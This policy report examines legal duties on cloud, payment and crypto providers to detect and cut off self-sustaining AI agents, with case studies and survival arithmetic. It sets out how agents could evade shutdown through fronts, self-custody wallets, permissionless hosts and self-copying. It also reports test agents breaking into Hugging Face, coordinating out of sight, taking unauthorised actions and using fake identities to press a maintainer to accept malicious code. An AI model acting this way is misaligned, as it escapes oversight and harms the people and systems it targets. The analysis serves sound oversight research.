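# Cloud and payment providers as legal enforcement points against self-sustaining AI agents

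## What does an AI agent need to keep itself running, and from whom?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of steps toward a goal, such as opening web pages, running code, sending messages or buying services. Usually a person or company pays the agent's bills and holds its passwords, so the agent stops running when they stop paying. An agent that could earn its own money and rent its own machines would be harder to stop, because it could keep running after its owner lost interest or cancelled their credit card.

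A self-sustaining AI agent would still depend on identifiable businesses for servers, models and money. Legislators could require those businesses to look for such agents among their customers and refuse to serve them. The duty could fall on cloud hosts, banks, card networks, crypto exchanges and issuers of stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. The main alternative is to regulate the companies that build AI models. How well duties on suppliers would work depends on what an agent has to buy and how easily it can find another seller when one refuses.

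### Who pays the bills

A self-sustaining agent is an AI agent that obtains the computing power and money it needs to keep running, without a human supplying them. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a "self-sovereign" agent, which meets stricter requirements. It works without real-time human oversight and covers its own costs without a fixed human sponsor. It can also move or copy itself between hosts, which makes it hard for any single actor to shut down, and it adapts its methods as conditions change.

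They expect these abilities to arrive in stages. At Level 1 a sponsor supplies the accounts, machines and money, and revoking the credentials ends the run. At Level 2 the agent controls its own funds, and its expected income at least covers its spending. At Level 3 it can copy itself across hosts, and at Level 4 it can reliably modify itself. An agent counts as self-sustaining from Level 2 on. Suppliers have the most power over it at Level 2, because it still runs on one particular host or behind one identity-checked account, and closing either one stops it, however large its balance.

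An agent that can spend money is not self-sustaining if a human provides the money and can stop providing it. Cloudflare's and Coinbase's designs both work this way. Cloudflare, a US company that delivers and protects websites, announced wallets for agents in August 2026, though at launch users could only reserve a name for one. 爱范儿's *AI终于能自己花钱了，曾让半个互联网崩溃的公司，给Agent做了个支付宝* (2026), a Chinese technology report, describes a main wallet that the human keeps and a capped one for the agent, so an agent with $10 in its wallet can lose at most $10. According to COINTURK's *Coinbase, yapay zeka için otonom ödeme altyapısı geliştiriyor*, a Turkish crypto-news report, the US exchange Coinbase gives the agent a sub-account of its owner's account, and the owner sets a daily ceiling and a limit per transaction.

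Agents on a platform called iLands are a borderline case of self-sustaining AI. They start with a budget of computing credit and look for paid work to extend it. When the credit runs out, they go inactive and stay inactive until someone adds money, according to *Πράκτορες AI αναζητούν εργασία*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney.

*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes a "Know Your Agent" check that would help a financial firm tell which kind of agent it is dealing with. The firm would ask who operates the agent, which legal person is ultimately responsible for it, what it can do, which accounts it may use, what evidence ties an action to an instruction, and who can pause the agent or revoke its access. For an owner-paid agent, all of these questions have answers. A self-sustaining agent may have no legal person responsible for it, or only the name of someone who stopped overseeing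 it long ago. That is a problem for any agent identity scheme, because its verifiable credential has to show both which agent is acting and which person or company answers for it.

### What the agent has to obtain

Kesari, Maya and colleagues (2017) observed that people who sell counterfeit goods, pirated media or illegal medicines online need customers, a host and a way to collect payment, much as lawful firms do. A self-sustaining agent has similar needs. Here, "provider" means any business that supplies an agent with servers, model access, payment services or network services.

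| Need | Usual provider | Fallback if the provider refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A server for the agent's own program | Cloud host or server-rental firm | Another host, or a hacked machine |
| A model | The model's developer, a reseller, or a host that rents machines for an open-weight model | A weaker model on cheaper hardware |
| Income | Freelance marketplaces, publishing platforms, trading venues | Direct payment from customers |
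| A way to hold and spend money | Bank, card network, crypto exchange, stablecoin issuer | Self-custody wallet |
| Domains and accounts | Domain registrars, email and phone companies, websites that require a login | Accounts that a human opens |

An agent's most demanding need is a model. It can buy access call by call from a developer or reseller, or it can rent a machine and run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Gulf News in *Experts warn rogue-like AI bots could target critical global infrastructure* that the smartest current models need massive data centers and that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host them. Those models therefore have few possible hosts. A host's refusal matters less for smaller models, which run on far more machines. Prices are also falling. Qu and colleagues report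 that, by MiniMax's own figure, the Chinese developer's M2.5 model costs roughly one dollar an hour to run under certain configurations, which still comes to about $24 a day for an agent that runs continuously.

Agents face a different problem with money. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of agents that trade and pay, notes that customer checks in finance assume a human account holder and that no jurisdiction licenses AI agents as financial institutions. It interprets international guidance on crypto businesses as making the company that runs the infrastructure responsible for checking every agent on its platform. Outside finance, the obstacles are more basic. 爱范儿 describes agents that reach a login page, a CAPTCHA or a card form and hand the task back to a human.

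A self-custody wallet works without a bank. Whoever holds its secret key controls it, and no company can open or close it. If the wallet holds stablecoins, however, the issuer can usually freeze them. The owner also has to find sellers who take crypto. Qu and colleagues name two services that sell access to models for cryptocurrency, OpenRouter and AI/ML API. Under x402, a newer payment protocol, a server answers a request with a price, the software pays, and the server delivers, with no web form or card number. A provider that sells this way may never open an account for the buyer, which is when customer checks normally take place.

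An agent needs every item on this list, since it can't run with money but no server, or with a server but no model. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, in the *Virginia Law Review*, points out that a business deal usually passes through several interdependent professionals who together protect against fraud. The equivalent protection against agents is much weaker, because the providers of any one need can substitute for each other. An agent whose host closes its account loses only a day if another host opens one. So a duty on nearly every supplier of one scarce item, such as machines able to run the strongest models, could do more than a duty on half the suppliers of every item.

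### Buying, fronting and stealing

An agent can get what it needs by buying it openly, buying it through a front, or stealing it. Buying openly means the agent deals with the seller in its own right, typically by using its own wallet to pay a business that doesn't ask for a name.

A front is a person or company that opens an account in its own name and passes the checks, while the agent supplies the money. Qu and colleagues point to RentaHuman, a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and somebody might also open an account for a fee. Know-your-customer (KYC) checks verify a customer's identity before an account opens and monitor the account afterwards. They are meant to identify the beneficial owner, the human who ultimately owns or controls the account. When an agent uses a front, the checks can instead identify a real person with genuine documents who has no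 control over the account.

When an agent pays its developer, though, a bank or exchange that traces the money has a chance of identifying that person. Qu and colleagues outline three ways to divide the earnings of an agent that copies itself. The copies can share a wallet with the developer, pay the developer a share of their surplus, or keep everything. They expect the first two arrangements to appear early, because developers profit from them.

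The remaining route is theft, either with a stolen password or by breaking into a machine, as OpenAI's agents did at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, told Gulf News that once an agent has left its developer's hardware, it either pays for new hardware or runs at the expense of someone who does not know it is there.

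Legal duties on providers mainly affect agents that buy services, whether openly or through a front. A KYC check can examine an agent or front that applies for an account, but it won't catch an agent that hijacks an existing one, because the host's record of the verified customer is still correct. A host that monitors usage might notice the intruder, but hosts and their customers already have reasons to want that kind of ordinary computer security. Stricter checks could push some agents from buying services to stealing them, if using a front comes to cost more than breaking into an account.

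### Kraakman's conditions for making a third party enforce the law

A provider duty is a legal obligation on a provider to check, refuse, report or cut off certain customers. The standard account of such rules is legal scholar Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), which defines gatekeeper liability as liability on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from wrongdoers. His examples included accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud.

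He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, carried over to disputes about the internet:

- The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty deters the wrongdoer.
- Private businesses have too little reason of their own to keep wrongdoers out.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever else the market offers.
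- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the costs that fall on innocent third parties.

Self-sustaining agents seem hard to deter through direct punishment. *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu, 2021) lists the situations in which such punishment fails: the authorities cannot identify or locate the wrongdoer, the wrongdoer has few assets or cannot respond to threats, or the wrongdoer is abroad. An agent whose owner has vanished could meet all of these conditions at once.

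The word "misconduct" is a bigger problem, because gatekeeper theory presupposes a wrong, and an agent that sells translations and pays its server bill on time has, on those facts, wronged nobody. A legislature would therefore have to either make it unlawful to run an agent that no one answers for or defend the duty as a precaution. Qu and colleagues make the precautionary argument that an agent seeking steady revenue may discover that illicit work pays better and drift toward it, even if its developer never intended that.

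Hosting providers have little financial reason to ask further questions of a customer who pays in full and causes no trouble. They already screen for stolen cards and abusive traffic because those lose them money.

Reliable prevention is the condition most in doubt. Hu notes that a wrongdoer can evade a gatekeeper by finding a less vigilant or more corruptible one, or by using a black market. Qu and colleagues conclude that centralized control over agents "affects prevalence, not existence." They are answering people who think cloud companies and governments will prevent such agents altogether, and the answer is fair, but they have no data on how large the effect on prevalence would be. Reducing prevalence may be enough for a legislator, since few laws eliminate what they forbid.

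*Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability* (MacCarthy, 2010) reports an old argument in internet law that governments cannot easily find wrongdoers online but intermediaries can, because they are best placed to monitor their own systems. Legal economists call such a party the least-cost avoider. The argument depends on the intermediary being able to monitor effectively. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998), a survey of when one party should pay for another's wrongs, found that holding employers and other principals liable is unlikely to reduce accident costs when they cannot monitor. A host that cannot tell a self-sustaining agent from any other customer would be in the same position.

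As for third parties, Kesari and colleagues warn that intermediaries under legal pressure demand identity documents from ordinary users, which erodes anonymity for everyone.

Gatekeeper duties also vary in how much they require. Kraakman distinguished whistleblowers, who alert the authorities, from bouncers, who refuse customers on simple grounds, and chaperones, who monitor and influence a client through a long relationship. A host acting as a bouncer might refuse anyone without a verified human behind the account, whereas a chaperone would keep monitoring what the server does. Whistleblowing is the lightest burden. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal, inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, under which lawyers and other gatekeepers would satisfy their duty just by reporting suspicions. A similar rule would cost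 hosts little, but it would leave the agent running until an official acted.

According to the 1998 survey, strict liability may discourage a firm from monitoring if what it learns can make it liable. Prodigy, an early online service, faced a similar problem in 1995, when a New York court treated it as a publisher, with a publisher's liability for defamation, because it had tried to screen its message boards. Making firms liable only for failing to take reasonable monitoring steps largely avoids this problem. The survey is about firms and their employees, but the incentive looks the same for hosts and their customers.

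### A provider duty and a model rule in one example

Suppose that an agent runs an open-weight model on a rented server and earns stablecoins by writing product descriptions. A model rule is a legal obligation on the developer of an AI model, such as testing, safeguards, reporting or liability. Such a rule might have required the developer to test, before release, whether the model could run a small business unattended. But the developer cannot turn the model off once the agent's creator has downloaded it. A provider duty would require the host to verify who rents the server and to shut it down if no one takes responsibility for it. That duty would apply whichever model the agent uses, but it would work only at hosts that obey the law.

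If the agent instead buys every model call from the developer, the developer is also a provider, so laws on developers and laws on providers can both apply to that company.

By 2006, peer-to-peer networks had removed many of the central services that courts could order closed. Zittrain expected regulators to turn instead to software developers, who might have to write programs that someone could recall or modify after release. Developers cannot recall open-weight models in this way, which is much of the reason attention is returning to intermediaries.

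### When closing accounts is enough

An agent that loses an account may open another. Whether it lasts depends on what it earns between closures. Let *y* be its daily income, *c* its daily running cost, *T* the number of days before a provider closes the account, and *K* the cost of starting again with a new account, a new server and perhaps a new front. An agent without savings lasts only if

**(y − c) × T > K**

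An agent that earns $5 a day (*y*) and spends $3 a day (*c*) saves $2 a day, so it needs 20 days to save the $40 (*K*) required to restart after a provider closes its account. If the closure comes after 30 days (*T*), the agent has $60, pays $40 to restart and keeps $20. If it comes after 10 days, the agent has only $20 and cannot restart.

These numbers are illustrative. The income is close to the roughly $5 in 30 hours that one developer says his agent earned, a claim that appears in OhmyNews' *'사용자 사망' 알리자, AI가 가장 먼저 한 행동... 섬뜩했다* and has not been independently confirmed. The cost of $3 a day is optimistic, because at MiniMax's price of $1 an hour it covers only three hours of work.

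Dividing by *T* gives an equivalent condition: *y* must exceed *c* + *K*/*T*. Qu and colleagues use a simpler break-even rule, in which expected revenue must at least equal operating cost, the sum of spending on inference (running the model), tools, cloud, transaction fees and failed attempts. Closures add the restart cost, spread over the life of an account. This adds $1.33 a day if accounts are closed every 30 days, and $4 a day if they are closed every 10 days.

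Each kind of provider duty affects a different term. The table starts from the 30-day case, in which the agent survives, and changes one thing at a time.

| Duty | Effect | Funds at closure | Cost of restart | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks at sign-up | *K* rises from $40 to $70 | $60 | $70 | Fails |
| Monitoring and faster closure | *T* falls from 30 days to 10 | $20 | $40 | Fails |
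| Marketplaces refuse agents or withhold payouts | *y* falls from $5 to $4 | $30 | $40 | Fails |
| Cheap hosts refuse, so the agent pays a dearer host or a front | *c* rises from $3 to $4 | $30 | $40 | Fails |
| An exchange or stablecoin issuer freezes the balance at closure | The surplus disappears | $0 | $40 | Fails |

Losing a dollar a day in income, or paying a dollar a day more in costs, can therefore stop an agent that earns little. An agent that earns more is harder to stop. At *y* = $50 and the same costs, it clears $47 a day, and a provider would have to close its account within about 20 hours to keep it from affording a restart. Savings also keep an agent running longer. With $100 in reserve, the agent that loses its account every 10 days, and falls $20 short at each restart, runs for 60 days before it stops.

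Unlike the other duties, freezing does not depend on the agent having a thin margin. It takes the whole surplus, along with any savings the agent keeps in the same place. But it requires a company with the power to freeze the funds, and no company has that power over bitcoin in a self-custody wallet.

A rule on models affects the same inequality mainly by changing *y*, for instance if safeguards make a model refuse lucrative fraud. It has little effect on *T* or *K*, which hosts and payment firms largely control. *T* also helps determine the replacement ratio, the average number of new copies that one running copy starts before a takedown.

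## How close are AI agents to paying their own way?

There is no well-documented public case of an AI agent covering its own running costs for months without human help. Developers have built most of the parts such an agent would need, and some agents have bought servers, sold small products or traded crypto. In nearly every case, though, a person opened the accounts or put up the money.

### The earning loop and the copying loop

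Qu and colleagues argue that developers could build a self-sovereign agent from existing crypto wallets, cloud servers and agent software. They describe the agent as a set of loops that run at the same time.

In the earning loop, the agent does paid work online, receives the money in a self-custody wallet, and uses it to pay its running costs. It keeps a reserve for failed jobs and bad weeks. As an example of possible income, Qu and colleagues cite the developer Benavides, who reported on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week.

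The copying loop starts once the agent has saved enough to pay for a second copy. It rents another server, transfers its code, settings, memory and keys, and starts a new agent that earns and copies in turn. Closing one server then no longer ends the operation. The family of copies lasts if

**rate of new copies > rate of takedowns**

Suppose each copy starts *r* new copies a day and runs for an average of *T* days before a provider closes it. The takedown rate is then 1/*T*, so the number of copies grows if *r* > 1/*T*, which is the same as the replacement ratio, *r* × *T*, being above 1. An agent that makes a profit of $2 a day and needs $40 for each new copy can start one every 20 days. If copies run for an average of 30 days, the ratio is 1.5 and their number grows, but at 10 days it is 0.5 and they die out.

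This arithmetic treats every takedown as a separate event. But a host could stop many copies at once if it recognized the same code on many servers, and so could a stablecoin issuer if it froze a wallet the copies shared.

In a third loop, the agent tracks its profits, failures and account bans, proposes a change to its own methods, tests the change, and reverses it if results get worse.

Qu and colleagues concede that no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet, and they name four obstacles:

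- Agents do badly at complete paid jobs. On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, even leading agents had a success rate of about 2.5%.
- Researchers rarely measure profit. An agent can finish a task and still spend more on model calls than the task pays.
- Small errors build up over long jobs, because the agent keeps relying on its own earlier output.
- An agent that rewrites its own instructions or memory can break things that used to work.

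The 2.5% score dates from 2025, before the models now in use, so it is a poor guide to the first obstacle today. The second obstacle is harder to assess because reports of what an agent earned usually leave out what it spent.

One reply to skeptics is that an agent could support itself with just one narrow trade and sit idle between jobs. Sitting idle would greatly reduce its costs, because storing an agent's files costs far less than running a model around the clock.

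### Conway's servers for agents

The most direct attempt to build these loops is Conway, a project that the developer Sigil Wen announced in February 2026. Its Automaton software is an open-source template for an agent that has to pay its own bills. According to Conway Research's project description, an agent that cannot pay "stops existing."

*Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article in the crypto publication Bankless, describes how the software regularly wakes the agent and checks its wallet and tasks. The agent cuts its spending when the balance runs low, and the loop stops when the balance reaches zero. An Automaton can earn money by creating products, launching websites and offering services to customers, according to Pplware's *Até onde pode ir uma IA com uma carteira de criptomoedas*, a Portuguese technology report. If it makes a profit, it can put part of the money into the wallet of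 a new copy of itself.

A companion service, Conway Cloud, accepts stablecoins as payment for Linux servers and access to models. Buyers don't need an account, a KYC check or a human to register. The service is an early example of a permissionless computing market, which could leave a gap in any legal duty placed on providers. According to Bankless, nobody had yet verified whether it delivers at meaningful scale.

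In a February 2026 interview summarized in TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), Wen said thousands of agents were already running on their own, upgrading themselves and using up $1,000 in server credits within minutes. He also said they were competing for revenue on prediction markets and through software businesses. These are a founder's claims about his own product, without independent confirmation. The only dollar figure among them is for spending, so even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether any Automaton broke even.

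Conway also depends on people more than its slogans suggest. An Automaton starts with money already in its wallet. Wen wrote in the project's public description that he had bought more physical servers for Conway Cloud, so an identifiable person is buying hardware for anonymous customers. *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*, a French crypto-news report from Cryptoast, recounts an objection from Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that Conway's supposedly sovereign agents depend on models from centralized companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His main complaint was about safety, because he thinks lengthening the feedback loop between humans and AI is bad for the world.

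If Conway Cloud resells model access from a large developer, that developer can cut off Conway, and every Automaton using that model would lose it at the same time. An Automaton running an open-weight model on one of Wen's servers would avoid that cutoff but still depend on Wen.

### One agent buys a server for another

A few days before Wen's announcement, an agent called Molty21 reportedly bought everything needed to start a second agent. Molty21 runs on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to messaging apps and other tools and prompts it on a schedule. The account comes from Roland Bewick, the New Zealand bitcoin developer behind the agent, and appears in Cryptoast's *Bitcoin rend possible la première reproduction d’un agent IA OpenClaw*.

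Molty21 rented a virtual server from LNVPS, paying from a bitcoin wallet made by the company Alby. It then bought model credits from the reseller PayPerQ and used the server and credits to launch the new agent, AuTomek. PayPerQ said this was the first documented case of an AI agent buying its credits autonomously. AuTomek began working on marketing for Alby.

Bewick said the process involved no human intervention, which is a fair description of the purchases but leaves out the preparation. By his own explanation, somebody first has to give the agent a bitcoin wallet and a language model. Cryptoast calls the bitcoin Molty21's pocket money.

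The episode is good evidence that an agent can do the buying half of the copying loop, because one found a host and a model seller that would take its money and got the pieces working together. But it provides no evidence that agents can do the earning half. To count as self-sustaining, Molty21 would have had to earn the bitcoin, and AuTomek would have had to earn enough to renew its server.

### Has any agent covered its costs?

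The most informative test so far is *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), a study from Japan that ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026. The agents were built on OpenClaw and used several models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT and a smaller open-weight model. They had no assigned task. Each model call reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that exhausted its budget would count as dead.

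The researchers gave the agents a starting balance of $600, which ran out before any agent earned enough to keep running. From May 9, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. The first income came in mid-June, on day 85, when a stranger paid $5, equal to eight hours of the allowance, for a book of essays that an agent called sami had compiled and published.

Some of the early spending was waste. One agent woke every five minutes through the night and went back to sleep, which cost a few cents each time and used most of its daily budget. The researchers fixed this by lengthening the interval between wake-ups.

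OpenClaw's default instructions tell an agent to have no independent goals and not to pursue self-preservation, copying or resources. In late April, the team removed that clause and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. The agents then started many more activities without prompting, although the team made other changes in the same period and can't say how much the new instructions contributed. The agents' earnings remained negligible.

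Masumori and colleagues give two reasons for the shortfall. First, models that competently solve the problems they are given are much worse at finding problems whose solution would help them survive. Second, online phone verification, CAPTCHAs and sign-up forms are designed for human users, and several of the agents' attempts to make money ran into blocked payment channels. People therefore created the accounts, repaired failures and added features that the agents requested.

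This second reason matters for the case for provider duties because websites put up these barriers mainly to stop spam and fraud, yet they still kept six agents from opening ordinary accounts. Checks aimed at self-sustaining agents might do more. But the experiment can't show how much of the failure the barriers caused, because the researchers never ran the same agents without them.

A different account of the experiment circulated in August. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a post on a business-training site, says the researchers gave each agent $600 and walked away, five agents died, and sami was still supporting itself. According to the post, this account comes from a single thread on X. It conflicts with the researchers' own account, in which they monitored the agents throughout and paid for all six after the starting money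 ran out. Sami could have become profitable between June and August, but the thread is weak evidence for that.

Agents have run businesses more successfully when people set up more of the business for them. Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in real commercial settings, installed an AI-operated vending machine at Anthropic's San Francisco office. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that within six months the machine was doing so well it had become "a bit boring," and that he doubted humans could do much better. He has an obvious interest in saying so. Even if he is right, people had arranged the machine, the site and the customers for the agent.

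The same company's radio stations went badly. Four AI models each ran a station for about six months, controlling its music, schedule and finances. Barrett Media (2026), a trade publication for broadcasters, reports that the only real sponsorship was worth $45. It also reports that Claude spent its station's budget on protest songs and tried to quit on air.

The table converts the reported earnings into daily averages. For comparison, running MiniMax's M2.5 continuously costs about $24 a day.

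| Agent | Reported income | Average per day | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blog-writing agent, from Qu and colleagues | About $200 in one week | About $29 | The agent itself; costs not stated |
| Four radio stations, from Barrett Media | A few hundred dollars in total over six months | Less than $1 per station | Stations and budgets |
| sami, from Masumori and colleagues | $5 in 85 days | About 6 cents | Accounts, repairs, starting money and an allowance |

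Only the blog-writing agent took in more than $24 a day, and only over a single week that its developer chose to publicize. Writing 2,000 posts takes many model calls, so its profit could have been much smaller than its income, or negative.

People who publicize their agents have a reason to select good results, so reports of poor results are useful. Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the public log of an AI that received $100 on a prepaid card and a target of $10,000 in 60 days. A human set up the accounts. On its second day, the AI had earned nothing. According to the log, another AI-run business selling similar products still listed $0 in revenue after about 200 days. Neither figure comes from an outside auditor, but a business that wants customers is unlikely to claim falsely that it has earned nothing.

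### Crypto agents and the people who fund them

Crypto seems to suit a self-sustaining agent best because the agent can trade at any hour, hold its own wallet and receive money without a bank. Thousands of projects claim to offer agents that do this.

In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with more than 1,900 crypto projects labeled as AI and classified 1,035 of them as trading or investment agents. They picked ten of these for close study, favoring large projects of different kinds. Three of the ten actively traded pooled money, two made passive investments, and five gave advice or ran simulated trades. Their finding about autonomy therefore rests on these ten projects and interviews with developers, not on the full 1,900.

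Even for the projects with public wallets, the researchers couldn't tell whether software or a person had approved each trade. A blockchain records which wallet made a payment, but the entry is the same whether an agent or its developer used the key. Regulators therefore can't tell from a public ledger alone whether a supposed agent controls the money it appears to spend.

The team behind ElizaOS, one of the two main frameworks for such agents, told Yu and colleagues that "LLMs cannot trade well" without human insight. More than 17,000 agents had launched on the other framework, Virtuals Protocol, by September 2025, but its team said that few had advanced abilities to carry out trades. The researchers include people at Pantera Capital, a crypto investment firm, and Ava Labs, a blockchain company, who have little reason to play the sector down.

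Their data end in early 2026 at the latest, and agents may trade better now. But *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (October 2026) still calls theirs the most systematic audit of the field and says there is no industry-wide evidence on how well trading agents perform.

These agents did receive money, mostly from people buying tokens associated with them. The tokens' value bore little relation to the agents' holdings. Axelrod's token was worth about $22.7 million at its peak, while the agent's treasury never exceeded $2,244. Across eleven projects, treasuries had gained $34.3 million at the latest count, much of it on paper, while 925,323 token holders had lost a combined $191.7 million. The tokens had fallen an average of 93% from their highs.

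Selling tokens may be a more promising way for an agent to survive than trading. The agent known as ai16z or Eliza had $138,957 in its treasury in November 2025, enough to run a MiniMax model for more than fifteen years at $24 a day. A token sale could free an agent from needing regular income, provided the agent itself controlled the proceeds. In the projects Yu and colleagues sampled, identifiable teams or token-holder organizations operated the agents, so someone could still turn them off.

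An agent could also lose its savings in a single transfer. In February 2026, a social media user asked Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot built by OpenAI employee Nik Pash, for a small donation, and the bot sent its entire holdings of one token, worth $441,000. The OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) attributes the transfer to a misreading of the request. Savings keep an agent running longer only if it can hold on to them, and no bank can reverse a blockchain payment.

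In regulated trading, by contrast, the agent trades through its owner's brokerage account, within permissions attached to that account, and puts the owner's money at risk. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) reports that customers of the US brokerage Robinhood had opened nearly 100,000 accounts for trading by agents by July 2026, holding more than $100 million in total, or roughly $1,000 each. Robinhood published those figures itself, and they measure adoption rather than profit.

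### Copying skills in the laboratory

Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. Its benchmark, RepliBench, covers obtaining money and computing power, taking a model's parameters from its developer, starting copies on new machines, and keeping those copies running. An agent that uses an open-weight model doesn't need to take the parameters from the developer.

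The first models that took the test could rent cloud servers but struggled to pass KYC checks. In its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to the third quarter of 2025, AISI found that later models had improved at several of the skills, though "only in controlled, simplified environments." BABL AI's summary of the report, *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards*, lists passing identity checks among the tasks where models were having more success.

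AISI built the benchmark to rule out danger, so a pass is hard to interpret. AISI reasons that a model that can't do the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but that a model that can do all of them still might not manage the whole process. For safety, the tests run in a sealed environment, with simulated payment processors and cloud providers where possible. A simulated host doesn't review a suspicious account a week later and close it, so the tests are better evidence of *K*, the cost of getting started, than of how long an agent would last.

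Models have also become much better at long tasks in general. AISI found that they could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time in 2025, up from less than 5% in late 2023. The models of 2026 are stronger still, so weak copying skills in the 2025 results would offer little reassurance now.

### Resources that agents did not buy

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, investigated and published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board they had no permission to use, and about 700 joined the attack.

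OpenAI was running these agents, so they had no bills to pay. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked. The attack shows that large groups of agents can get into another company's systems and coordinate while doing so. The incident didn't test whether they could then keep themselves running on the victim's machines unnoticed.

Later that month AISI had a similar problem with its own tests. In 10 of 122 runs of its cybersecurity challenges, an agent took unauthorized action on the live internet, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with some of its safeguards switched off, took the other two. In the most serious case, the agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake online identities and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer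 noticed the problem and refused.

AISI knows of no real-world harm from these attempts. According to its technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, it is uncertain how far the model recognized that it was acting against real people. That uncertainty matters more to how much blame the model deserves than to the lesson for providers. An agent registered an account on GitHub, the code-hosting site, under an identity it had made up. A sign-up process that accepts an email address and a plausible name may not stop an agent that lies. The maintainer, who looked at what the account was doing, was a better check than the sign-up form.

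Humans built the 2026 "Skynet" campaign, which the security company Symantec reported. It is evidence of how criminals use agents, but provides little evidence about whether an agent would turn to theft on its own.

Theft could earn an agent far more than any income in the table above. Anthropic tested models on flaws in smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on blockchains, and found that the value they could steal in simulation had roughly doubled every 1.3 months over a year. The company did not test this on live blockchains, where owners fix flaws and rival thieves compete for the same money.

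### Buying, with somebody else's money

Of the three ways an agent could get what it needs, buying has the strongest evidence. The clearest example is Molty21's purchases, which involved real sellers, real money and a second agent that worked afterwards. Conway set out to make such purchases routine. But agents have failed to earn the money first. Where they hold substantial sums, the money has come mainly from developers, researchers or token speculators.

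The evidence for fronts is less direct. People opened the accounts for the OpenLife agents and for Running Unattended, much as a front would, but they stayed in charge of the projects and could end them. This arrangement could become a front without anyone planning it if the person stops watching the agent and it keeps paying the bills.

The evidence that AI agents support themselves by theft is weaker than for any other method, though the evidence that they have the skills to steal is the most alarming. The agents in the Hugging Face and AISI cases already had machines to run on, and they broke rules while pursuing a test result. An agent short of money might use the same skills to pay for its server, but neither case shows an agent doing so.

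For legislators, this means most of today's agents still have a reachable human sponsor whom an ordinary know-your-customer (KYC) check could identify. Identifying the sponsor is harder when a seller takes payment directly from an agent's wallet, because the person who funded the wallet may never deal with the seller.

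## What could cloud hosts be required to check?

The US government has been trying since 2021 to make cloud hosts verify their customers' identities. As of December 2026, the main binding result is an export-control rule for foreign data centers that rent large amounts of AI computing power to companies from China and other restricted countries. No US law appears to require a host to identify a customer who rents one small server, which may be all the hardware a self-sustaining agent needs. China requires cloud hosts in general to identify their customers, but the European Union has no such general requirement.

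### The executive orders and the 2024 proposal

The American effort began with the SolarWinds breach, discovered in 2020. Hackers linked to Russia had entered US government networks, partly by hijacking Microsoft cloud services. In January 2021, shortly before leaving office, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring US cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. Industry objected, and the work stalled early in the Biden administration (Allison and Triolo 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*).

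Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on October 30, 2023, cloud companies would also have to tell the government when foreign customers used their machines to train large AI models that could help with hacking. On January 29, 2024, Commerce published a proposed rule covering this requirement and the earlier one.

The proposal applied to US sellers of "infrastructure as a service," meaning rented servers and similar products on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Going by Allison and Triolo's account and a summary from the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a host would have had to:

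- write a customer identification program, certify it to Commerce every year, and use it to verify foreign customers and their beneficial owners;
- collect names, addresses, payment details, phone numbers and internet addresses;
- make foreign resellers run similar programs, and close the account of any reseller that didn't;
- report foreign customers' training of large models that could help with hacking, including the expected computing power, the dates and the customer's security practices;
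- close or restrict accounts when Commerce ordered "special measures" against a foreign hacker, or against customers in a country where many sellers supplied hackers.

Hosts needed only a "reasonable belief" that they knew who the customer was. Violations could bring civil penalties, criminal fines and up to 20 years in prison.

Allison and Triolo expected a final rule before the end of 2024, but none seems to have followed. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a fall 2025 article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, still called the rule a draft. By then, Trump had revoked Executive Order 14110, the main basis for the reports on training, on his first day back in office. The revocation did not affect the separate 2021 order, so Commerce could in principle still finish the rule's identity checks.

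The cloud rules might face a lawsuit. Both orders behind them relied heavily on a 1970s law that gives the president emergency powers over the economy and also underlies US sanctions. Allison and Triolo noted that some legal scholars worry that overusing the law could provoke a court challenge and weaken both the sanctions system and the cloud rules.

### Export controls on rented chips

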